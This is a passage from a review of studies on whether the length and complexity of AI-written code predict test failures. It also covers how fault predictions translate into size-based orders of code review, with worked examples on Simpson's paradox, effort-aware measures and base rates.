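Several later studies adjust for length or include it among the predictors, but they measure the complexity of code given to a model rather than code the model writes. In *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 repair 271 incorrect programs, translate 535 Python programs into C, and predict the output of 162 HumanEval programs. For all three tasks, they computed the metrics on the program in the prompt, so the translation results relate to the complexity of the original Python rather than the model's C.

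Xie and colleagues used the partial correlation formula to adjust for length. The table gives each metric's correlation with the model's success before and after the adjustment. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Metric | Repair | Translation | Predicting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | – / – | – / −0.73 | −0.78 / −0.67 |
| Halstead difficulty | −0.97 / −0.93 | −0.90 / −0.70 | – / – |
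| Maintainability Index | – / – | – / – | – / −0.72 |
| Cognitive complexity (weighted by nesting) | −0.82 / – | – / – | – / – |

*Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models* (Xie and colleagues, ICML 2026) concludes that the classical metrics have no consistent correlation with performance once length is controlled. This is true in the sense that no metric correlates with performance on all three tasks. But the paper also states that controlling for length makes the correlations systematically disappear, which its own table contradicts. Four correlations were significant before the adjustment and five after it, and only one of the original four lost significance. The conference abstract states only that the classical metrics have no consistent correlation with performance, which the results support better.

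The size of these correlations is misleading. Xie and colleagues sorted the programs by each metric into about ten groups, then correlated the groups' median metric values with their average success. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual programs, as it did when Basili and Perricone grouped Fortran segments by size. Xie and colleagues also repeated the calculation with 9, 10 and 11 groups and reported the significant result with the largest absolute correlation, which biases the figures away from zero. With ten groups, an adjusted correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so a dash could stand for a substantial correlation. If a metric follows length closely, a few changes in rank among so few groups could greatly alter its adjusted correlation.

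Xie and colleagues propose their own metric, LM-CC, based on how uncertain a language model is as it reads the code. At each token, a small model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy of those probabilities is high when many continuations seem plausible. LM-CC splits the code where entropy is high or where a structure such as a loop ends, and arranges the pieces in a hierarchy according to nesting. It then adds up two quantities over all the pieces:

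LM-CC = 0.8 × total branching + 0.2 × total nesting level

A piece's branching is the number of smaller pieces directly inside it. LM-CC grows in proportion to n for n conditions in a row and to n² for n nested conditions, while cyclomatic complexity is n + 1 in both cases.

After adjustment for length, LM-CC's correlations with success were −0.93 for repair, −0.97 for translation and −0.92 for predicting output. It was the only metric that worked for all three tasks, although Halstead difficulty did equally well for repair. The comparison favours LM-CC, because Xie and colleagues chose its two components and the weight of 0.8 using the same tasks, while the classical metrics had fixed formulas. Grouping also raised LM-CC's correlations, so they do not show that it could predict success on a single program nearly perfectly.

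Xie and colleagues also had a model rewrite programs to lower their LM-CC without changing their cyclomatic complexity. With the rewritten programs, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 13.4% to 16.2% for repair, from 42.2% to 46.5% for translation and from 97.8% to 98.3% for predicting output. The samples had only 58, 99 and 60 programs, respectively. Xie and colleagues told the rewriting model to make the code more readable and did not keep its length fixed, so shorter programs or clearer names could have produced the gains. In the repair task, the rewritten programs still had to fail their tests, but the rewriting could have removed some of their mistakes.

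Two other studies of how models read code point more towards length. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a given output was correct for a given Python program and input, then tried to predict the models' successes from about 300 static metrics. The average AUC was 0.55 with all the metrics and 0.63 with a selected few, and they attribute what correlation there was largely to length. Hiremath's *Code Comprehension in LLMs* (2026) tested how well a DeepSeek model traces data through short Kotlin programs and found that lines of code was the metric most consistently associated with errors.

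*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) found that accuracy fell steeply as complexity rose. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly predicted the outputs of 94% of simple functions but only 53% of complex ones. The paper's regression included four complexity metrics but not lines of code. The functions came from five benchmarks, and all 72 complex ones were from the two hardest, LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard. Complexity, length and the source of the task therefore changed together.

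These studies could help someone decide when to trust a model's explanation of existing code. They provide little evidence about which AI-written functions are wrong, because a model can write a long program correctly and still fail to predict its output.

### Predicting failures from solutions and patches

Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, gave six models 865 coding tasks from four benchmarks and counted how many models failed each one. On LiveCodeBench, failure was clearly related to both the cyclomatic complexity and the length of the reference solution (the correct answer that comes with a task), with R² values up to 0.32 for the metrics tested. On HumanEval and MBPP there was almost no relation, perhaps because those solutions average only six or seven lines and the models solved most of the tasks.

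The results for BigCodeBench-Hard are harder to interpret. Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues report R² values of 0.14 to 0.15 for length and nesting depth, but p-values of 0.07 to 0.09. An R² of 0.14 over all 148 tasks would be highly significant, so the p-values can't come from an ordinary regression on the full set. A comparison with LiveCodeBench is more informative. Solutions on BigCodeBench-Hard average 16 lines, about half as many as on LiveCodeBench, yet all six models failed on 51% of its tasks, compared with 20% on LiveCodeBench. Many of the failures came from vague instructions combined with strict tests, and length and complexity metrics don't measure either of these.

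Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, made the best predictions of test failure from static features. They used 45,769 tasks in which an agent running Qwen3-Coder had to fix a problem in an existing project. The agent attempted most tasks several times. From 54 features of the reference patch, the project and the instructions, they predicted whether any attempt would pass the tests, with an AUC of 0.863 compared with 0.5 for the majority baseline.

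The strongest predictor was the number of lines that the reference patch deletes. The next two strongest predictors measure how scattered the patch is: the number of separate places it changes and the average distance between them. The arrangement of a change may therefore matter as well as its size, but Al-Haque and Johnson did not fit a model with size alone, so it isn't clear how much arrangement adds. Using only features of the project gave an AUC of 0.839. The training and test tasks often came from the same projects, so the predictor could have partly learned which projects were hard.

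A reviewer can't use this predictor directly, because a reference patch exists only when someone has already solved the problem. The same limit applies to *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app problems. Its median reference patch had 7 lines for tasks that models solved and 106 lines for tasks they didn't.

In *OmniCode* (2026), agent-written patches that failed scored higher on a measure of patch complexity than those that passed. That difference alone does not show whether complexity is related to failure independently of size. The only explicit length-only baseline, in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), uses the length of the prompt rather than the code. It had an AUC of 0.657, compared with 0.842 for a predictor that used the model's internal state.

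*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) comes closest to what a reviewer would need because it relates test results to the size of the agent's own patches. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, the agent solved 81.7% of tasks when it changed 1 to 4 lines and 41.7% when it changed more than 100. The median number of lines added was 3 for solved tasks and 8 for unsolved ones. But patch size was no longer a statistically significant predictor of failure in a regression that also included two measures of how hard other models had found each task.

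## Task difficulty and unfinished code as rival explanations

Patch size probably lost its significance in the *Kozuchi Agent* regression because hard problems need larger patches and agents often fail at hard problems. Difficulty may also explain the link between complexity and failure, since a task with many special cases needs many branches and is easy to get wrong. Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues found that models failed more often on LiveCodeBench tasks whose reference solutions were long and complex. The models' coding style can't explain that finding, because the reference solutions don't depend on it.

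Holding length fixed doesn't rule out task difficulty as an explanation, because length is only a rough measure of difficulty. Suppose one 30-line function lists the currency of each country and another 30-line function finds overlapping hotel bookings. The second has more decisions and comes from a harder task. Across many such pairs, complexity would correlate with failure even if a simpler answer to the same task would have been just as likely to fail.

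Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, estimated how much complexity depends on the task. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3 each solved the same 85 problems in C#. The correlation between any two models' complexity scores was between 0.63 and 0.69. If each score were the sum of a part shared by all the models and an independent part, the shared part would account for about two-thirds of the variation. Some of the shared part may come from similar training data rather than the task, since models that have seen the same well-known solution may all reproduce it.

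The same study found almost no correlation between correctness and any of its metrics (below 0.18 in either direction). Only 16 of the 340 answers failed, so this is weak evidence that complexity is unrelated to failure. With so few failures, a correlation of 0.18 could mean the failed answers were almost one standard deviation more complex than the others.

### How difficulty can reverse a comparison

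Difficulty can do more than exaggerate a link between length and failure. It can make the link point the wrong way, as in these invented results for 200 answers:

| | Short answers that pass | Long answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All tasks | 78 of 100 (78%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Long answers pass more often than short ones on both easy and hard tasks, but much less often overall, because 80 of the 100 long answers are for hard tasks, compared with 20 of the short ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If half the answers of each length were for hard tasks, 60% of the short answers and 67.5% of the long ones would pass.

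A reviewer who knows nothing about the tasks should still start with the long answers, since 49 of them fail compared with 22 of the short ones. But a programmer who tells the model to write shorter answers because of these totals might get more failures.

### Unfinished answers

Difficulty tends to make failed answers longer than correct ones, but unfinished answers have the opposite effect. A model may reach its output limit halfway through a function, return a placeholder, or leave out some of the cases the task requires. The resulting code is short, contains few decisions and fails its tests.

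A few such answers can hide a strong link between length and failure. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to equally difficult tasks:

| | Length | Number of answers | Number that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | 5 lines | 10 | 10 |
| Finished, shorter | 20 lines | 60 | 6 |
| Finished, longer | 60 lines | 30 | 9 |

Among the finished answers, the failure rate rises from 10% at 20 lines to 30% at 60 lines, and the failed ones average 44 lines. Including the unfinished answers lowers the average for failed answers to 28 lines, compared with 31 for correct ones, which makes longer code seem slightly safer.

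Researchers can easily detect answers that a model did not finish writing by checking whether the model reached its output limit, whether the code is valid, and whether it defines the requested function. An answer that leaves out a required case is harder to detect because the code looks complete. Discarding such answers would also be wrong, since the omission is the mistake that a reviewer needs to find. Sepidband and colleagues suggested that omissions like these explain why GPT-3.5's failed answers tended to be simple. A low complexity score could help find them, but only if it is compared with what the task needs. For example, a score of 3 is normal for a function that averages a list but suspiciously low for one that calculates income tax.

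Missing code matters more in larger projects. *ProgramBench* (2026) had models rebuild whole programs from scratch. Over 1,800 runs, solutions that passed more tests tended to contain more code, probably in part because a program with missing features has fewer lines. But the relation was noisy, and many large solutions scored poorly. Solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests were generally shorter than the original programs, so a short program is not necessarily incomplete.

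### Stronger models that write more

Studies that combine answers from several models must also account for differences in ability between the models. If stronger models write longer code, long answers will pass more often simply because stronger models wrote them.

Task difficulty probably affects the largest comparison of passing and failing code, a LiveCodeBench study in which Huang and colleagues combined programs from 73 models. Passing programs were longer on average, even though harder problems led to longer programs and models fail hard problems more often. Difficulty alone should have made failed programs longer, so something else must have outweighed its effect.

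Huang and colleagues suggest that some failed programs were incomplete. They also found that models with higher pass rates generally wrote longer programs. Their figures for individual models allow a comparison that removes differences between models and some of the differences in difficulty. The table shows average lines of code for five of the ten models with published figures, each of which had the highest pass rate of any model from its organisation:

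| | Medium, all programs | Medium, passing | Hard, all programs | Hard, passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (High) | 22.3 | 21.8 | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0 | 23.9 | 47.8 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 30.2 | 27.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 19.2 | 18.1 | 25.7 | 32.3 |

Within a single model and difficulty level, passing programs were usually shorter than the average for all programs, so the failed ones must have been longer. This held for all ten models on medium problems and eight of the ten on hard problems. Across all 73 models, however, passing programs were longer than failed ones. As in the invented example, the direction of the link depended on what the researchers compared.

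Even the comparison within one model does not show that long programs are riskier in themselves. Problems labelled "hard" vary in difficulty, and a model probably passes the easier ones, which may also need less code. Averages for passing programs are also unreliable when a model passes few problems, which may be why Mistral-Large is an exception on hard problems. *PROBE* (2026), another benchmark study, found that models' correct solutions to its hardest problems were much shorter and less complex than the human reference solutions. But most models solved only a handful of those problems. The solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which solved the most, were closer to what models wrote for easier problems.

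When Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, the tendency for better models to write longer code was weaker. HumanEval's functions are short, which leaves less room for a model to omit something or for a better model to write more.

### Longer code for the same tasks

A cleaner test would make a model's code longer or more complex without changing the task or the model. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, came close to this. Ashrafi took GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini and had each of them solve all 164 HumanEval tasks in six ways, for a total of 1,968 answers. In the simplest arrangement, called Basic, the model wrote the code in one step. The others added up to three roles, all played by the same model:

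- An analyst wrote a plan before the model wrote any code.
- A tester criticised the code without running it, for up to three rounds.
- A debugger ran the code on some visible tests and had the model repair it if it failed.

The six arrangements fell into the same two groups for both models and on every metric. The basic, debugger-only, and analyst-debugger arrangements produced lean code, while the analyst-only, analyst-tester, and three-role arrangements produced heavier code.

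| | Heavier group compared with lean group |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 53% to 60% more |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 33% to 44% higher |
| Halstead volume | 73% to 132% higher |

The heavier code did not pass more often. Pass rates ranged from 84% to 92%, a difference of about 13 tasks. The two lean arrangements with a debugger had the highest rate for each model, and some of the heavier arrangements passed fewer tasks than Basic.

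One HumanEval task is to return the largest element of a list. With GPT-4o mini, all three lean arrangements produced the same two-line function, which called Python's `max`. All three heavier ones produced the same ten-line function, with a loop, a check for an empty list and a type check. Both versions passed. When Ashrafi considered only tasks that all six arrangements had passed (127 for GPT-4o and 124 for GPT-4o mini), the arrangements split into the same two groups, so the extra code did not come only from failed attempts at hard tasks. All 1,968 answers were valid Python and defined the required function, so the difference did not come from obviously unfinished code.

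These results show that a model can write much longer code for the same task without becoming noticeably more accurate. They are weaker evidence that the extra code is harmless, because planning may have prevented about as many mistakes as the extra code introduced. The debugger could also check answers against tests, an advantage unrelated to complexity. The fairest comparison is between Basic and analyst alone, since neither used test results. Even this comparison is mostly about size, because the number of lines increased more than the number of decisions.

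Ashrafi also concludes that the debugger makes an analyst's code simpler. That is hard to reconcile with the procedure, in which the debugger did nothing if the code passed the visible tests. Analyst alone had a pass rate of at least 84%, so adding a debugger should have left most of its answers unchanged, but the median length with GPT-4o fell from 8 lines to 5. With GPT-4o mini, the answers from analyst with debugger were identical to Basic's on at least 74% of tasks. The arrangements may have differed in some other way, such as the wording of the prompts. Such a difference would not affect the overall comparison of lean and heavier code, but the possibility makes it risky to credit the debugger with the simpler code.

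The study had only one answer per task from each arrangement and did not test whether the more complex answers within an arrangement were more likely to fail.

### Comparing answers to the same task

To find out whether complex code is more likely to be wrong when task difficulty is held constant, researchers need many answers to each task from one model. They can then compare the complexity of passing and failing answers to the same task.

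Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that shows why comparisons across tasks are not enough. AUC compares the risk scores of pairs, each made up of a failed answer and a correct one. Some of these pairs come from the same task and others from different tasks, so

AUC (all pairs) = λ × AUC (same task) + (1 − λ) × AUC (different tasks)

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same task. A score that depends only on the task is the same for every answer to it, so its AUC within a task is exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. If a study has only one answer per task, λ is 0, and its AUC can't show whether a score separates good and bad answers to the same task.

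The formula also works for groups of tasks, such as the easy and hard tasks in the invented example. Treating longer answers as riskier gives an AUC of 0.65 over all pairs, which looks moderately useful. But the AUC is only 0.46 for the roughly 35% of pairs that come from the same difficulty group, and 0.75 for the rest, which come from different groups. Length looks useful in this example only because it separates hard tasks from easy ones.

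In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found a similar gap in real data. They drew ten answers per problem from each of two open models and tried to predict which would pass, using the models' internal states and output probabilities rather than code metrics. One predictor for Qwen3-Coder read the model's internal state before the model had written any code, so it had information only about the problem. Its AUC was 0.89 over all answers but 0.51, about chance, among answers to the same problem. A version that read the internal state after the model had written the code did better within problems, with an AUC of 0.62, but its overall AUC was almost the same, at 0.90.

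The same design would work for complexity metrics. Researchers would have one model write perhaps 20 answers to each task, with enough randomness to make them differ, and set aside those it did not finish. Then they could fit

log odds of failure = α(task) + β₁ × complexity + β₂ × log(lines)

with a separate constant α for each task. These constants absorb everything that makes one task harder than another, so β₁ describes how the odds of failure change with complexity among answers of equal length to the same task. Fitting the model again with the unfinished answers included would show how much they matter. It would also be useful to fit it with length alone, in the same way that *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) checks whether an agent's stated confidence predicts success better than the number of steps it has taken.

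A β₁ close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would mean that complexity predicts failure only because it varies with length and task. Complexity could still help a reviewer find hard tasks, but not choose between two equally long answers to the same task. A clearly positive β₁ would mean that complexity helps predict failure even after accounting for length and task. It would not prove that branching causes mistakes, because a model that has misunderstood a task may write convoluted code as a result.

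Comparing answers to the same task requires a lot of data, because a task contributes only if some answers pass and others fail. If a model fails a task 10% of the time, ten answers have a 65% chance of including both outcomes. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance is about 10%. The answers also have to differ in complexity, and on short tasks they may not, as the many identical answers in Ashrafi's study show. Since answers to the same task resemble one another, researchers should calculate margins of error by resampling whole tasks, as Campos and colleagues did.

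No published study appears to have made this comparison for complexity metrics, though suitable data exist. Huang and colleagues used LiveCodeBench submissions, which contain ten answers per problem from each model, but analysed only the first. *code_transformed* (2025) computed complexity metrics for 32 answers per problem from each model, then averaged them to compare models with human programmers. For changes to existing projects, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) used 7,291 patches by 15 systems for SWE-bench Verified, and 400 of the tasks had both successful and failed patches. An analysis of these patches' complexity would also have to allow for differences in the systems' ability.

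Comparing answers to the same task gives some indirect evidence about analyser findings. Kadam had models write several answers and chose one using a ranking based partly on static analysis. If answers with fewer warnings were more likely to be correct, choosing from a larger set should have raised the pass rate. Instead, the pass rates of two Gemma models fell as the number of answers grew on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with more tests. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, the method made no clear difference to correctness.

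## How a prediction becomes an order of review

A metric can help a reviewer decide what to read first even if it predicts failure only because hard tasks lead to long code. How much it helps depends on how much effort the reading takes. The same predictions can lead to opposite orders of review under different limits on effort.

### One set of predictions, two orders

Suppose a model has written five outputs, and a team knows from experience how often outputs of each length fail:

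| Length | Chance of failure | Expected failures per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100 lines | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 40 lines | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 20 lines | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 10 lines | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Assume for now that a reviewer notices any mistake in an output they read. If they have time for one output of any length, the 200-line output is the best choice because it is the most likely to be wrong. If they have time for 100 lines, they could read the 100-line output and find 0.35 failures on average. They could instead read the three shortest outputs, which total only 70 lines, and find 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45 on average.

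Most real reviewing falls between these two cases. Before reading any output, a reviewer has to find out what the task was and how the code fits into the rest of the program. If that takes as long as reading c lines, the return on the reviewer's time is the chance of failure divided by (lines + c), and the best order depends on c:

| Cost of opening an output | Best order, by length |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 20, 40, 100, 200 |
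| 50 lines | 100, 40, 20, 200, 10 |
| 150 lines | 200, 100, 40, 20, 10 |

In this example, smallest-first order is best if opening an output takes less effort than reading 10 lines, and largest-first order is best if it takes more than reading about 133 lines. Between those values, the best order is a mixture of the two.

### Effort-aware measures

AUC and accuracy do not account for reading time, so a 10-line function counts as much as a 1,000-line one. Effort-aware evaluation counts the faults that a reviewer would find for a given amount of reading, which researchers nearly always measure in lines of code.

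The simplest effort-aware measure is the share of faulty items that a reviewer finds in the first 20% of the lines. Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, trace the 20% to a finding that about 20% of a project's files contain about 80% of its faults, but they add that the number is not special.

The other common measure, Popt, covers the whole order. Imagine a chart with the share of lines read along the bottom and the share of faulty items found up the side. Each order of review produces a curve, and a better order has a larger area S under its curve. The best possible order starts with the items that have the most faults per line, and the worst possible order is the reverse. Popt places an order m between the two:

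Popt(m) = 1 − (S(best) − S(m)) / (S(best) − S(worst))

The best order scores 1, the worst 0, and a random order about 0.5.

To see how these measures can disagree, suppose the team has 100 outputs of each length in the example. That makes 500 outputs and 37,000 lines, and about 130 of the outputs are wrong. A reviewer reads 20% of the lines, or 7,400:

| | Smallest first | Random order | Largest first |
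|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs read | 304 | 100 | 37 |
| Wrong outputs found | 46 | 26 | 18 or 19 |
| Share of outputs read that are wrong | 15% | 26% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Popt | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Reviewing the largest outputs first scores higher on AUC, and half of the outputs the reviewer opens are wrong. Reviewing the smallest first scores higher on Popt and finds two and a half times as many wrong outputs, but the reviewer has to open eight times as many outputs. Tests on real programs show the same pattern.

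### Size alone against trained models

A new project has no record of past faults to train a predictor on, so cross-project prediction trains on data from other projects. Zhou and colleagues compared such models with ordering code by size alone, either largest first (ManualDown) or smallest first (ManualUp), in *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (2018). Neither ordering needs training data, yet they predicted faults as well as or better than most of the published models. The comparison covered 72 studies, according to Xu and colleagues.

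Zhou and colleagues took the published models' scores from the original papers, which had used different set-ups and reported different measures. *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised methods for effort-aware cross-project defect prediction* (Ni, Xia and colleagues, 2020) reran the comparison with every model under the same conditions. It used 82 projects from four public datasets and four trained models that had done well in earlier benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (Herbold, 2018), compared 26 approaches on cost because few earlier papers had checked whether predictions saved money.

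These are Ni and colleagues' averages for the largest dataset, PROMISE, which has 62 projects:

| | Smallest first | Largest first | Four trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.58 to 0.59 |
| Faulty modules found in 20% of lines | 27% | 8% | 26% to 29% |
| Modules opened in 20% of lines | 68% | 3% | 22% |
| Sound modules opened before the first faulty one | 19 | 1 | 3 to 6 |
| Popt | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.39 to 0.45 |

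Largest-first order had a higher AUC than every trained model in all four datasets (0.73 or 0.74, against 0.53 to 0.70). To turn the order into yes-or-no predictions, Ni and colleagues labelled the largest half of each project's modules as faulty. That half contained 72% to 78% of the faulty modules, depending on the dataset, but also 86% to 93% of the code, so a reviewer who followed the predictions would have to read nearly the whole program.

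Smallest-first order had the best Popt in all four datasets, but its advantage within a realistic budget was small. Reviewing modules in random order until 20% of the lines had been read would find about 20% of the faulty modules. With smallest-first order, the figure was 26% to 28% in three datasets but only 18% in the NASA dataset. In the NASA projects, a reviewer would also have opened an average of 1,268 fault-free modules before reaching a faulty one. The number varies enormously between projects, so that average isn't typical, but even the PROMISE average of 19 would frustrate most reviewers.

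One row of the table is doubtful. Ni and colleagues report exactly the same share of modules opened for all four trained models in every dataset, which is unlikely for four different orders. The comparison between smallest-first and largest-first order doesn't depend on those figures.

Ni and colleagues then trained a model to estimate each module's chance of being faulty and combined that estimate with the module's size. For measures that ignore effort, they ranked modules by the chance multiplied by the number of lines, and for most effort-aware measures, by the chance divided by the number of lines. They report that the model did at least as well as largest-first order in most comparisons of the first type, and clearly better than smallest-first order in most of the second. *Toward a consistent performance evaluation for defect prediction models* (2023) objects that this gives a different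 order for each type of measure, when someone using the tool needs one order. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, since no single order did best on both types. It matters less to a team that knows how much effort its own reviews take, because the team can choose the formula in advance.

### Ranking changes instead of modules

Reviewers on GitHub usually read changes rather than whole modules, and the best-known dispute about simple review orders concerns changes. In *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* (2016), Yang and colleagues used 227,417 changes from six open-source projects, including Mozilla and PostgreSQL. The share of changes that had introduced a fault ranged from 5% to 36% across the projects. Yang and colleagues tried 12 orders, each sorting the changes by one metric from lowest to highest, and compared them with trained models. The best of these models was a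 regression that predicted faults per line changed.

The most successful simple order put changes to the shortest files first, with length measured before the change. The first 20% of changed lines in this order contained 43% of the changes that had introduced faults, compared with 31% for the regression. Its Popt was 0.71, compared with 0.58. Yang and colleagues did not try sorting by the size of the change itself, so the result supports starting with changes to short files but does not show whether to start with short changes.

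Fu and Menzies repeated the analysis with the same data and got almost identical figures, but disagreed about what they meant because Yang and colleagues had averaged over the projects. When Fu and Menzies looked at each project separately, about half of the 12 simple orders did worse than the best trained model at finding faulty changes in the first 20% of lines. Someone starting a new project would not know which of the 12 to use, so Fu and Menzies used each project's past changes to choose one. The chosen orders found 42% of the faulty changes on average.

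They describe their paper as refuting Yang and colleagues, but the disagreement is narrower, because their method did no better on average than always sorting by file length, which found 43%. Past data kept them from choosing a bad order, but a team that already knows to sort by file length gains little from it. The false alarms they found are more damaging, since only 19% of the changes a reviewer would open under their chosen order had introduced a fault, compared with 46% for a random forest, a standard type of trained model.

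*Supervised vs Unsupervised Models* (Huang, Xia and Lo, 2017) explains why sorting changes by file length, shortest first, finds so many faulty ones. Changes vary greatly in size. The largest change in one project, Columba, modified about 87,000 lines, or 13% of all the lines changed in that project. Changes to short files tend to be small, so a reviewer can get through many of them before using up the budget. In a typical test period, the reviewer would open 516 changes, 2.3 times the 223 opened using the regression, but would find only 1.4 times as many faulty ones.

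The file-length order also began with an average of 53 false alarms, compared with 1 for the regression, in the corrected count. The researchers' first figures, 70 and 4, were too high because of a programming mistake. The researchers cite a survey in which practitioners said they would not accept a fault-finding tool whose first ten suggestions were all wrong.

Huang, Xia and Lo then tried a compromise. A trained classifier picks out the changes that are more likely than not to contain a fault, and the reviewer reads those from the smallest upwards. These are the averages for the first 20% of changed lines:

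| | Regression | Shortest files first | Classify, then smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes found | 31% | 43% | 46% |
| Share of changes opened that were faulty | 20% | 16% | 29% |
| Share of all changes opened | 33% | 60% | 33% |

With the compromise, the reviewer found slightly more faulty changes than with the file-length order, and opened little more than half as many changes. Size was most useful here for ordering changes that something else had already marked as risky.

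The results also depend on the review budget. In Mozilla, reviewing 20% of the changed lines in a typical test period would still mean reading about 80,000 lines. With a budget of 5%, the file-length order found 16% of the faulty changes and the regression found 12%, but the file-length order was clearly ahead in only two of the six projects instead of five. *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) also found that simple orders often match or beat trained models when measured by the faults found after reviewing 20% of the lines. It recommends paying more attention to the share of warnings that are correct, because this strongly affects whether developers accept a tool.

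### Whether short code has more faults per line

Smallest-first order makes sense only if faults increase more slowly than length. Researchers often describe the relation with a power law:

expected faults = a × lines^b

If b is 1, doubling the length doubles the faults, and every line is equally worth reading. If b is below 1, short code has more faults per line. If b is above 1, long code has more, and reviewing the longest code first would be best under either kind of budget. In the example with five outputs, the chance of failure rises fivefold while length rises twentyfold, which corresponds to a b of about 0.54.

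In *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship* (2009), Koru and colleagues modelled how the risk of faults changed with class size in Mozilla, Cn3d, JBoss and Eclipse, rather than dividing faults by lines of code. In all four, larger classes were more likely to have faults, but the risk rose more slowly than size. So they recommended that teams with limited time give more priority to small classes.

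Syer, Nagappan and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness*, describe an earlier result from their group that shows how slow the rise can be. In Mozilla, the rate at which developers fixed faults in a module rose by 44% for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of its size, so b is about 0.36. A module twice as long had 29% more fixes, and one ten times as long had 2.3 times as many, which is less than a quarter as many per line.

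Syer and colleagues point out that Koru's group used the dates when developers fixed faults, because the dates when faults entered the code are much harder to obtain. The two dates might be years apart if a fault goes unnoticed in a module that few people use. This difference could affect the results, because the group's statistical method, survival analysis, models the time until an event.

Ni and colleagues' data allow a rougher comparison, between the smallest half of each project's modules and the largest tenth:

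| Dataset | Smallest half: faulty modules | Smallest half: lines | Largest tenth: faulty modules | Largest tenth: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEEEM | 26% | 8% | 26% | 53% |
| NASA | 20% | 14% | 34% | 44% |
| PROMISE | 29% | 10% | 24% | 49% |
| RELINK | 28% | 7% | 20% | 45% |

A large module was several times more likely to be faulty than a small one. But in every dataset, the smallest half of the modules had more faulty modules per line of code than the largest tenth, from about twice as many in NASA to nine times as many in RELINK.

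These ratios exaggerate the difference because they count faulty modules rather than faults. Suppose every line has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, so that fault density is the same everywhere. Reading one 1,000-line module then finds 0.63 faulty modules on average, and reading a hundred 10-line modules finds about 1.0, although the expected number of faults is 1 in both cases. The shares of faulty modules and changes in the tests above are biased in the same way, in favour of smallest-first order.

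The relation between size and faults also varies between systems. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) studied five consecutive releases of a large telecommunications system and found that size did not usefully predict which modules were prone to faults. A team should therefore check its own records before relying on either order.

### Why most warnings can be false

Many tools flag some items as risky instead of ranking them all. Whether a flag is worth following depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that contain mistakes.

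Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs and 10% of them are wrong. A tool flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and 180 of the 900 correct ones. Only 60 of the 240 flags, or a quarter, are right. The tool is the same in every row of this table:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
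|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| 10% | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| 2% | 12 | 196 | 6% |

As models make fewer mistakes, false alarms will make up a larger share of a tool's flags, even if the tool works as well as before. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the tool would have to flag under 7% of correct outputs, down from 20%, for half of its flags to be right.

Fu and Menzies' results show this effect in real projects. In Bugzilla, 36% of all changes had introduced a fault, compared with 59% of the changes that a reviewer would open using the random forest. In Mozilla, the figures were 5% and 27%. With the simple order that Fu and Menzies chose from past data, 4% of the changes opened in Mozilla were faulty, no better than opening changes at random.

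A flag can be useful even if most of the outputs it marks are correct. In the example with a base rate of 10%, 60 of the 240 flagged outputs are wrong, compared with about 24 in a random sample of 240. The 760 unflagged outputs are less likely to be wrong than average, but 40 of them are still wrong, so a team can't treat the absence of a flag as approval.

Outputs that a tool flags for being long or complex also take longer to read. In the PROMISE projects, the largest 20% of modules contained 40% of the faulty ones, twice as many as a random 20% would. But they also contained 66% of the lines, so for a reviewer with limited time, flagging the largest modules was worse than choosing at random because it found fewer faulty modules per line read.

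### Severity

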